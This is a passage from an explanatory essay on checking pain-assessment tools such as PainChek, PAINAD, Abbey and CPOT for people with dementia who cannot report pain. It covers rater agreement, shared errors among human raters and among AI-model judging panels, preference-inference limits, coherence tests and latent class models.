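A correlation measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the scores differ. If one rater always scored four points higher than the other, their correlation would be a perfect 1, even though many patients would move into a higher pain category. An ICC that requires exact agreement would be lower. The study's ICC was 0.690, not much lower than the correlation, although the methods section does not mention the ICC or specify a version.

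Agreement on total scores can also legitimately differ from agreement on categories. Two raters who score a patient 1 and 6 both record "none", while raters who score 6 and 7 record different categories. The average score at rest was 3.6, so most patients were well inside the lowest band. A few patients with high scores can then produce much of the correlation. Agreement on the category matters more for a nurse who acts on it.

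The researchers also repeated the analysis without six items that require knowledge of the patient's past week, such as altered sleep, because hospital staff may not know this. Agreement at rest rose to 86.7% and kappa to 0.280. The ICC also rose, and the researchers concluded that reliability had improved. But removing items can only lower a score, which moves more patients into "none" if the cut-offs stay the same. The published figures fit this, since the chance agreement implied by kappa rose from 0.745 to about 0.815. After movement, agreement rose slightly without the six items, from 70.2% to 72.3%, but kappa fell from 0.420 to 0.326.

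PAINAD, like PainChek, can have low reliability at rest. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia*, a systematic review, cites one study in which PAINAD had an ICC of 0.24 at rest and 0.80 during movement, though two other studies found high agreement. People at rest show fewer signs of pain and differ less from one another, which lowers any ICC. If a tool is mainly for checking on people who are sitting quietly, testers should report its reliability at rest separately.

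### Agreement between tools

Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If PainChek measures pain, its scores should rise and fall with those of other pain scales. Sampson and colleagues compared PainChek with PAINAD and the Abbey Pain Scale. On the Abbey scale, an observer scores six kinds of sign from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more counts as pain.

PainChek's correlation with PAINAD was 0.528 at rest and 0.787 after movement, and its correlation with the Abbey scale was 0.762 at rest. But the same researcher scored all three tools in the same session. If she had decided that a patient looked miserable, she might well have scored the voice and body items higher on every form. The second researcher scored only PainChek and a scale of general physical discomfort. The three pain tools also cover many of the same signs, and the authors expected PainChek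 to agree well with the Abbey scale because the two have similar foundations.

The discomfort scale covers symptoms such as shortness of breath, and a high score means that symptoms are well controlled, so it should correlate negatively with PainChek. At rest the correlation was −0.555, about as strong as PainChek's correlation with PAINAD. PainChek could therefore be measuring general discomfort as easily as pain, and these figures don't show which, because the two can occur together.

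A correlation also doesn't show where each tool's cutoff between pain and no pain lies. The cutoff is what matters to the patient, and it differs greatly between tools.

| Tool | In pain at rest | In pain after movement |
|---|---|---|
| PainChek | 17 of 120 ratings (14%) | 32 of 96 ratings (33%) |
| PAINAD | 25 of 63 patients (40%) | 18 of 35 patients (51%) |
| Abbey | 27 of 63 patients (43%) | Not used |

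On a ward of 60 such patients at rest, PainChek would identify about 9 as being in pain and the Abbey scale about 26. Even if all 9 were among the 26, the tools would disagree about 17 people. The paper reports 60% agreement between the two tools across four pain levels and calls it substantial. Given the shares in each category, chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.15 again.

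PainChek's threshold isn't necessarily too high, since the Abbey scale and PAINAD may be flagging people who are frightened or breathless rather than in pain. But if a ward switched from one of those scales to PainChek, its recorded pain rate would fall by two-thirds even if no one felt better.

### Separate raters in the US study

A simple remedy for the shared-rater problem is to give each tool to a different person. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) had one rater use PainChek and another use the Abbey scale to assess 103 US nursing-home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Neither rater saw the other's scores. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

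PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* describes this study's design in more detail. The residents lived in five homes in Iowa and New York, and a caregiver had judged each of them unable to report pain reliably. The two raters assessed each resident at the same visit, at rest and after movement, up to ten times over as many as 16 weeks. The company set a target for each Abbey category in advance.

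| Abbey category | Agreement with PainChek | 95% confidence interval | Target | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7% to 96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0% to 76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4% to 86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7% to 100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

This study gives better evidence of convergence than the London study, because one person's impression could not influence both scores. It also reports agreement for each level of pain, so a large number of comfortable residents can't mask poor results for the others. However, the targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet, and both results would have missed the stricter target for mild pain.

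The agreement rates also start from the Abbey result, but a nurse using the app starts from the PainChek result and needs to know how often the Abbey scale would confirm it. Mak and colleagues report predictive values of 75.5% for no pain, 89% for mild, 82.8% for moderate and 38.3% for severe. If "predictive value" has its usual meaning here, the Abbey rater recorded some pain in about a quarter of the cases where PainChek's result was "none". The woman in the chair, who scored 4, could have been one of those cases.

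In this study the Abbey scale served as the clinical reference standard that the FDA requires, but its reliability is limited. Its ICC when raters repeated the assessment was 0.59, compared with 0.73 for PainChek, and the company behind PainChek also warns about this limitation. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reports good evidence that Abbey raters agree with one another (0.75 to 0.88), but judges the overall evidence for using the scale to be limited. Random error in the Abbey scores would lower the agreement between the two tools even if PainChek were perfect.

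When raters repeated the PainChek assessment, the app gave the same category only 66.7% of the time. Only 25% of residents first rated as having severe pain stayed in that category, as did 52.9% of those rated as having moderate pain. Pain can change between assessments and few residents scored that high, so these figures don't measure the app's error alone. Still, they mean a nurse should not treat one high reading as conclusive.

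Repeated assessments of the same person can also repeat the same error. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, also used separate blinded raters, a researcher and a nurse, and collected 302 pairs of scores from 22 residents, about 14 per resident. If one resident's stiff face distorted the scores on both tools on Monday, it probably did so again on Thursday. An analysis that treats the 302 pairs as if they came from 302 different people will make the result look more certain than it is.

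### Two raters can agree and both be wrong

Better study designs can make agreement more informative, but agreement still doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 40% of the residents in a home are in pain. Two raters each identify 70% of the residents in pain and correctly judge 90% of the others to be comfortable. Each rater is then right about 82% of residents (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9).

Suppose 40% of residents are in pain, and two raters or tools each detect pain in 70% of those residents and correctly find no pain in 90% of the others. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of the residents in pain (both detect it in 49% and both miss it in 9%) and on 82% of the comfortable residents (both are right about 81% and both are wrong about 1%). Overall agreement is 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.82, or 72.4%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree 100% of the time, but each is still right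 about only 82% of residents.

| Per 1,000 residents | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 724 | 1,000 |
| Agree and are right | 682 (94% of agreements) | 820 (82% of agreements) |
| Both find no pain | 522 | 660 |
| In pain although both find none | 36 (7% of the 522) | 120 (18% of the 660) |

A second rater is a better check when their errors are independent of the first rater's, even though the two then agree less. When two raters with independent errors both find no pain, 7% of those residents are in pain. When the raters make identical errors, the figure is 18%, the same as for one rater alone, so the second adds nothing. Yet a study that reported only kappa would show a perfect 1 for the raters with identical errors and about 0.39 for those with independent errors.

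Real observers fall somewhere between the two. Nurses who took the same training may share its blind spots, and a face stiffened by Parkinson's disease will look blank to all of them. In the London study, the researchers learned about each patient's past week from a brief conversation with a ward nurse. If the nurse had not noticed that a patient was sleeping badly, both researchers could have missed it and still agreed perfectly. Some statistical models estimate raters' error rates from their pattern of agreement, but they need assumptions about how the errors are related.

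### Several AI models as judges

The same arithmetic applies when developers ask several AI models to judge a case and treat a majority as confirmation. A developer could give five language models the care notes on the woman in the chair and ask each whether she is in pain. Five matching answers would look like strong evidence.

Researchers have measured how far such models share their errors, using tasks with known answers. They mark each model right or wrong on every item and calculate r, the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. They then use r to calculate how many independent votes a panel of n models is worth, which is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]. Nine models count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. If r is above 0, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many models are added.

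Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

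Kohli found that shared difficulty, meaning that some items are harder for every model, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on that task. Asking the models to reason step by step made the shortfall slightly worse, and keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93. People share errors too. In the same study, ten human labels were worth roughly four to six independent ones, under the simplifying assumption that the people were interchangeable.

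More capable models make fewer errors, but their errors may overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, their error correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. High accuracy on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, such as how someone is feeling.

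Varying the prompt or the developer reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two sets of responses that people had labelled and 0.71 on a set that GPT-4 had labelled. *RoPoLL* attributes the difference to similar training and scoring standards. If a pain model learns from another model's labels and then passes a check by a third, all three could be making the same mistake.

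Counting each vote separately also overstates statistical certainty, as it does with repeated assessments of the same residents. In one sample from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the votes as independent gave a z score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while counting each pair once gave 1.52. On one category of questions, the choice of test changed the conclusion in 28% of samples.

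None of these studies involved pain, and their figures may not apply to it. The effective number only summarizes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, but no such examples exist for people who cannot report their pain. A developer would have to measure shared errors in people who can report their pain and argue that these errors overlap about as much in people who can't.

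Until then, it makes sense to choose judges who are likely to fail in different ways. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But because the small models were much weaker, the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three frontier models from different companies reached together. Five models reading the same notes about the woman in the chair would all miss a wince that nobody wrote down. A care assistant who turns her in bed might notice it, and the assistant's disagreement with the models would be a reason to examine the hip.

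## What can be checked without any outside measure

A developer who has only scores and records, such as years of care notes and thousands of ratings, can detect some faults from them. But more data of the same kind cannot settle every question, and a tester should know which questions it leaves open before planning any checks.

### One pushed spoon, many possible wishes

At lunch in a nursing home, a man with advanced dementia pushes away the spoon. The care assistant concludes that he doesn't want to eat. She may be right, but he may also be hungry and not recognise the food, have a sore gum, or push away anything that comes near his face.

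Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot decide between such explanations from behaviour alone. They describe a person by two hidden parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1 for that person. The planner p, which contains all the person's skill, confusion and bias, turns those values into actions. Together, R and p produce the policy π, which is what the person does in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

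Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. A planner that ignores R and always produces π is enough to prove this. With that planner, any wish an observer attributes to the man fits everything he does.

These four pairs all fit the man's behaviour. That may seem contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

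| What he wants | How his wants lead to actions | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| To skip this meal, along with many other ordinary wants | Mostly sensibly, with the particular lapses his illness causes | Long, because it must describe the lapses |
| The opposite of all that | He reliably does the reverse of what he wants | About the same |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits | Close to the shortest possible |
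| To do exactly what he does | At each moment he does what he wants most | Close to the shortest possible |

Any pair of wants and planner that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much shorter than π. The "fixed habits" pair is π with a reward of zero attached, which puts it near the minimum length. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore favours empty descriptions such as "fixed habits", and it cannot distinguish a man who wants to stop eating from one who wants to eat.

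Armstrong and Mindermann argue for one step without proving it, that a realistic description is longer than the empty ones. They point out that it would have to specify the strength of every bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the favoured pair is a single character, but that would only build the answer into the language.

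The reversed reading, that people do the opposite of what they want, is implausible for most adults. It is less implausible in dementia, because the illness can damage the link between wanting and doing. A hungry man who no longer recognises his food may turn away from a meal even though he wants to eat.

Economists and machine-learning researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields' methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, even under this assumption, choices determine the reward only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. If the man always takes soup over porridge, his choices can show which he prefers, but not whether lunch in that dining room is pleasant or miserable for him. Rawat and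 Rust describe ways to determine the missing term, such as treating the value of one option as known, or observing the person in two sufficiently different environments. A convenient guess about the term may be good enough for predicting his next choice, but not for a welfare score, which is supposed to measure that term.

### Why longer records do not help by themselves

Alpay and Alpay (October 2026) quantify this limit in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. Their paper is about AI systems that read personal diaries, but the argument applies to any archive. Suppose two situations would produce the same records but call for different actions. In one, the man pushes the spoon away because he has had enough, and the care assistant should stop. In the other, his gum hurts, and she should call a dentist. If nobody has looked in his mouth, the care notes could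 be identical in both situations. If they are, any method that uses only the notes will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

The method receives the same notes in both worlds, so in both it recommends stopping with the same probability, s, and the dentist with probability at most 1 − s. If s is 0.7, the method is right 70% of the time when he has had enough, but at most 30% of the time when his gum hurts. Its accuracy in the worse of the two worlds can't exceed 50%, which it can reach only when s is 0.5. Another ten years of the same kind of notes would not raise that limit.

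A method that does badly in the worst case can still be right most of the time. If sore gums explain only one refusal in twenty, a method that always recommends stopping is right 95% of the time. But that figure has to come from an outside source, perhaps a dental survey, and the method would still give the wrong recommendation for every resident with a sore gum.

A long record can also contain less evidence than it seems to. "Refused lunch" may pass from the assistant's note into the handover sheet, the weekly summary and an AI system's digest, so that one pushed spoon is recorded four times. Alpay and Alpay recommend tracing each record to its origin so that copies don't count as new evidence. They also tested a small language model on 32 invented cases, asking each question with the answer options in both orders. With every source labelled, the model got 45 of 64 answers right from the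 original records. That fell to 34 when the researchers added one summary that contradicted the record, and to 32, the same as guessing, when they added five copies. When software removed the summaries first, the score was necessarily 45 again because the model received the same input as before. The model has only half a billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better, but a developer whose system reads care notes could run the same test in an afternoon.

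### What gets round the limit

Alpay and Alpay list three things that can distinguish the two worlds: a reliable declaration of preference, an intervention, or a justified reason to rule one world out. If the man can still nod when asked whether his mouth hurts, the records would differ between the two worlds. Treating the gum and seeing whether he eats would also distinguish them, so experiments that change the person's situation can reveal more than years of extra notes.

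People rule out possibilities all the time by assuming what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong called the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People largely agree on when someone is angry or too drunk to think straight, so a system could borrow the assumptions behind those judgements. A commenter objected that the way people read one another is no easier to identify than what they want. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either problem was insoluble.

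People mostly learn to read one another from people without dementia. Someone without dementia who pushes food away usually doesn't want it, but the same inference may not hold for the man with the spoon because of his illness.

A developer can also learn the link between behaviour and goals from cases with known answers. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behaviour paired with known goals, without assuming how the goals produced the behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals well even from very poor demonstrations. But the method requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the training cases, so a developer who trained it on people who can state their wishes would have to argue that the link also holds for people who cannot. If the developer instead assumes a model of behaviour, a tiny error in that model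 can, in some settings, produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals, according to a proof the paper cites.

Looking inside the decision-maker can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and choosing to stay in the hand. She might want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confident manner that he will win. Her move is the same either way. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who read the code could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program stand for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

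### Coherence tests

An estimate that nobody can confirm may still contradict other estimates from the same source. Economists use such contradictions to judge surveys of what people would pay for goods with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They cannot check whether a cleaner river is really worth $300 to a household, but they know something is wrong if the household is as willing to pay $3,000 as $30.

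Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published water-quality survey to six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model acted as adviser to a household of four and had to recommend a yes or no vote on a clean-up policy. The nine policies covered three levels of improvement in each of three regions. The researchers posed each policy at ten annual tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked every question ten times, which gave 16,200 votes.

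The price test checks whether support falls as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes less often as the tax rose when the river basin was far away, but voted yes at almost any tax for their own basin. Support from the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed a clear decline as the tax rose, to 0% and 8% at the highest tax.

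The scope tests check whether a model values a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one it includes. Almost every model passed when the larger good was a more thorough clean-up, and the one violation was small enough to be noise. The models differed more when the larger good was a bigger region. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value than the local basin it contains in five of eight comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score. On the income test, no model's value fell as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, but many values at an income of $200,000 were above the highest tax offered, so the test could not measure them fully.

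The same tests work for a system that estimates welfare or recommends treatment. Here they are for the 86-year-old woman in the chair.

| Survey test | Version for a welfare estimator | A coherent result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Ask whether she should have a hip operation, and raise the expected recovery from 5 painful days to 60 | Support falls |
| Scope, larger good | Take an hour's notes that mention ten minutes of groaning, and add another ten minutes | Estimated distress does not fall |
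| Scope, distant good | Move the groaning to the notes of the resident next door | Estimated distress falls |
| Income | Keep the operation the same, and raise her life expectancy from two months to five years | Support does not fall |

A tester can also change details that should not affect the estimate, such as the person's name, her room number or the order of the notes, and see whether the estimate changes.

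Each prediction needs a reason, and the reason may not hold for everyone. The parents in Shaban's study who recognised their child's pain by a loss of expression would not expect more crying to mean more pain. Some tools also pass automatically, so their passes are not evidence for them. PAINAD passes the scope test this way because an extra sign can add points but never remove them. The tests are more useful for language models and trained face detectors, which can fail them.

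It makes sense to start with the price test, because an estimator that always gives the same answer is always consistent. Alexander and Kling make this point about the models with flat demand curves, for which the other tests are uninformative. A pain estimator that rated every resident as comfortable would also pass any test that only required its estimate not to fall.

Asking the same question in two formats can also expose faults. Haiku had voted yes to a $3,000 tax for a poorer household, but when the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Letting it reason before answering multiplied its figures by 2.8. For pain, a tester could ask for a rating from 0 to 10 in one session and a yes or no to painkillers in another.

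Passing such tests shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored price, scope and income test, but at an income of $75,000 their values averaged about four and six times, respectively, those of people in the original survey. Those people may also be wrong, but the models can't both be right if one gives the same river a much higher value than the other does. A simple rule, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, would also pass. So would a pain estimator that only counted words such as "groaning" in residents' notes.

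An incoherent result can also come from the way a question is asked. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so a habit of choosing the last option could explain some of the flat curves. A tester should rule out such artefacts before blaming the model's judgement.

### Correcting a count for known error rates

The manager of a nursing home may want to know how many residents are in pain, not which ones. Suppose a tool flags 34% of them. Some of those residents are false alarms, and the tool has missed others who are in pain. If p is the true share in pain, Se the tool's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, then

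share flagged = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It solves this equation for p:

p = (share flagged + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the share of residents in pain, p, is 0.24 ÷ 0.6, or 40%. If the sensitivity is really 0.5, p is 0.24 ÷ 0.4, or 60%. In a home with 200 residents, that is a difference of 40 people, but the observed rate is 34% in both cases.

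The correction becomes less stable as sensitivity and specificity get closer to adding up to 1, where a tool does no better than chance. PAIC15 flagged 55% of the Dutch residents who could report. Measured against their reports, its sensitivity was 0.69 and its specificity 0.49, and with these values the correction brings the 55% down to the 24% who reported pain. If the specificity were 0.55, the correction would give 43%. A manager who uses the correction should therefore report the result for a range of plausible sensitivities and specificities.

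### Estimating error rates from agreement

Without a criterion, the error rates are unknown too. Latent class models are meant to estimate them from the pattern of agreement between raters or tools, treating each resident's true state as a hidden category. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979 for clinicians who had judged the same patients. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority view, and calculates how often each clinician disagrees with these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to clinicians who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

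Whether the result is unique depends partly on the number of unknowns. Two yes-or-no tools can give four combinations of results. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only three are independent.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent figures | Can the data fix the unknowns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools, one population | 5: two sensitivities, two specificities, one share in pain | 3 | No |
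| Two tools, two populations | 6: as above, plus a second share in pain | 6 | Just, if the assumptions hold |
| Three tools, one population | 7: three sensitivities, three specificities, one share in pain | 7 | Just, if the assumptions hold |

Suppose two tools both flag 20.2% of residents, each alone flags another 13.8%, and neither flags the remaining 52.2%. If the tools are equally accurate, better than chance, and independent in their errors, all three of these explanations fit the figures.

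| Share in pain | Sensitivity of each tool | Specificity of each tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Any share of residents in pain from about 17% to 57% fits the data equally well, and assessing more residents of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can supply the missing figures. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions. The condition must be more common in one population than the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent among individuals with the same true state.

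For pain, it is hard to find two groups that differ in prevalence but in which each tool is equally accurate in both. A tester might compare a hip fracture ward with a quiet day room, because more people on the ward are in pain. But pain from a broken hip is also likely to be stronger and easier to see, so both tools will probably be more sensitive on the ward. If the tester chooses two similar wards to avoid this, the shares of people in pain may be too close together. In a study of a parasite test in African livestock, *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, the researchers had planned to treat live animals and animals at slaughter as two populations, but infection was about equally common in both. They merged the groups and added prior assumptions about the accuracy of one test. A developer of a pain tool would have to justify such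 assumptions with evidence from another source.

Even when there are enough data to estimate all the unknowns, two solutions remain. Swapping the labels "in pain" and "comfortable" for everyone, and adjusting the error rates to match, gives an identical fit. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed wishes. Testers rule out the reversed solution by assuming that the tools are better than chance, which is reasonable for most tools.

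### What shared errors do to these models

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why tests may make the same errors, and both apply to pain scales. The tests may measure the same thing, or they may all be more sensitive when the condition is severe.

Suppose 40% of residents are in pain, and half of them show it clearly. Three raters each detect 95% of the clear cases and 45% of the others, for an overall sensitivity of 0.70. Each also flags 10% of comfortable residents. A model that assumes the raters' errors are independent fits the results perfectly, but it estimates that only 28% of residents are in pain and that each rater's sensitivity is 0.88. It overstates sensitivity because it counts many residents with less visible pain as comfortable. If the raters made identical errors, the same model would estimate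 their accuracy as perfect.

The tester could not tell from the fit whether the raters' errors are independent. Three raters give seven independent figures for seven unknowns, so none are left over to test that assumption. If the model allows two of the three raters to share errors, both in residents with pain and in those without, there are nine unknowns and still only seven figures.

Adding more tools helps if they work in different ways. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, used four tests in one population, which gives 15 independent figures. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms for errors those two might share, but treated them as independent of the other tests, which worked differently. The pain tools PAINAD, the Abbey scale and PainChek are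 closer to that pair, because all three depend on visible or audible behaviour.

The tester still has to choose which shared errors to include. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) reports Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different patterns of shared error can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, on a pig disease, calls this dependence on the chosen model the "key caveat" of the method. A tester who uses latent class models should fit several plausible versions and publish all the results. If sensitivity comes out between 0.45 and 0.55 in every version, the tool probably misses a lot of pain, unless all the versions share a mistaken assumption. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 would leave it unclear how much pain the tool misses.

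### Simulated people whose wishes are known

A developer can also invent a population, decide what each person feels or wants, and check whether the method recovers those feelings or wants. The method failed a small test of this kind in the example with three raters.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, did this on a large scale for a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out. Real preference data has no answer key, so Nowak wrote one first. The key specified the moral types, regional differences and biases of an artificial population. Software then generated 104 million responses from that population, using the same code that runs the real questionnaire. The model had to recover the hidden structure from these responses, and it passed all 16 checks that Nowak had set in advance. It put seven ethical criteria in the right order and recovered the hidden groups fairly well. Nowak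 notes that two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest.

Nobody has yet trained the model on real data, and the real study will be several orders of magnitude smaller than the simulation. A test with millions of artificial people can show that the code works and that the method could find the answer given enough data, but not that the method would work on a study of 59 people, like the one in Berlin. Developers should also run the simulation at the size of the study they can afford.

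The more serious weakness is that the developer also decides how simulated people behave. If simulated residents push the spoon away only when they have had enough, a system built on that assumption will score well. A harder test would have 30% of the residents push it away because of a sore mouth, without telling whoever runs the system, and count how many the system misreads. If the system gives confident wrong answers, the developer has found a fault without disturbing any patients. A pass shows only that the system can handle the kinds of behaviour the developer thought of.

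### AI systems as subjects

Some researchers apply similar checks to AI systems, in case such systems have welfare. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let them choose between four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics and another held hostile criticism. When free to explore, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 42% and 55% of their letters from the favourite room, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is about what chance would produce. When the hostile room paid ten times as many coins as the favourite one, Sonnet 4 read more letters there, while Opus 4 still slightly preferred its favourite topics. The researchers also gave the models a human well-being questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204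 when they asked it to put its answer in a code block, so the questionnaire was not measuring one stable state. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare. Agreement between a model's statements and its choices is a form of convergent validity, but training shapes both, so they could agree even if the model had no welfare. Researchers also have no group of similar systems whose reports they already trust, as they do for people with dementia.

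## Testing on people who can report, then applying the result to those who cannot

A tester cannot tell from scores and records alone how much pain a tool misses. The most common source of other evidence is similar people who can still say what they feel. The tester scores these people with the tool, asks them about their pain and counts the errors, then assumes that the tool makes errors at about the same rate in people who cannot answer.

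### Heart-surgery patients who woke up

Intensive care suits this method because many patients there lose the ability to report for only a few hours or days. The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) is a checklist for such patients. A nurse gives 0 to 2 points each for facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and how well the patient tolerates the ventilator, for a total out of 8. For patients without a breathing tube, the nurse scores vocal sounds instead of ventilator tolerance.

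*Validation of the critical-care pain observation tool in adult patients* (2006) describes the original test, on 105 heart-surgery patients in Quebec. Researchers observed 33 of them while they were unconscious and intubated, 99 while they were conscious but still intubated, and all 105 after the tube came out. In each period, they scored patients at rest, while staff repositioned them in bed, and 20 minutes later. They also asked patients to report their own pain during the two conscious periods.

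Gélinas and Johnston (2007), in *Pain Assessment in the Critically Ill Ventilated Adult*, give the main results of that test. CPOT scores correlated with patients' reported pain intensity at 0.40 to 0.59. When a score above 2 during turning was treated as pain, sensitivity was 86% and specificity was 78%. These figures come entirely from conscious patients. While the 33 patients were unconscious, the researchers had no reports to compare with the scores, so they could not count errors.

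Gélinas and Johnston then tested the English version on 30 conscious and 25 unconscious ventilated patients in Montreal. During turning, 18 of the conscious patients indicated that they were in pain and 12 that they were not. Of the 18 in pain, 12 scored above 3 (a sensitivity of 67%), and of the 12 not in pain, 10 scored 3 or lower (a specificity of 83%). One more missed case would have lowered the sensitivity by almost six percentage points. The scores had a correlation of 0.71 with reported pain intensity, but this was calculated from only nine patients, because most of the others were too weak or drowsy to use a scale from 0 to 10. Heart rate and blood pressure rose during turning, but they did not predict which patients would report pain.

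Researchers have since tested the CPOT on other groups. *Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool* covers 110 ventilated patients in Portugal, and *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* covers children having orthopaedic surgery. In *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults*, Gélinas, Bérubé and colleagues (2021) tested a revised version on patients with brain injuries.

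| Patients | Score treated as pain | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults after heart surgery | Above 2 | 86% | 78% |
| Ventilated adults in Montreal | Above 3 | 67% | 83% |
| Ventilated adults in Portugal | Above 2 | 71% | 80% |
| Children (moderate to severe pain only) | 2 or more | 61% | 94% |
| Brain-injured adults, revised version | 2 or more | 77% | 69% |

Some of this variation comes from small samples and different cut-offs. In most of these studies, the researchers also picked the cut-off that worked best in their own sample, which makes a tool look somewhat better than it will be on new patients. *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, a review of reviews, gives an overall sensitivity of 74.3% and specificity of 76.8%, based on 25 studies and 3,220 patients. It rates the quality of those studies as doubtful, partly because of how they selected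 patients. So even among people who can report, a tester who applied one group's sensitivity figure to another group could be far wrong.

### Six scales, and one scale in 28 countries

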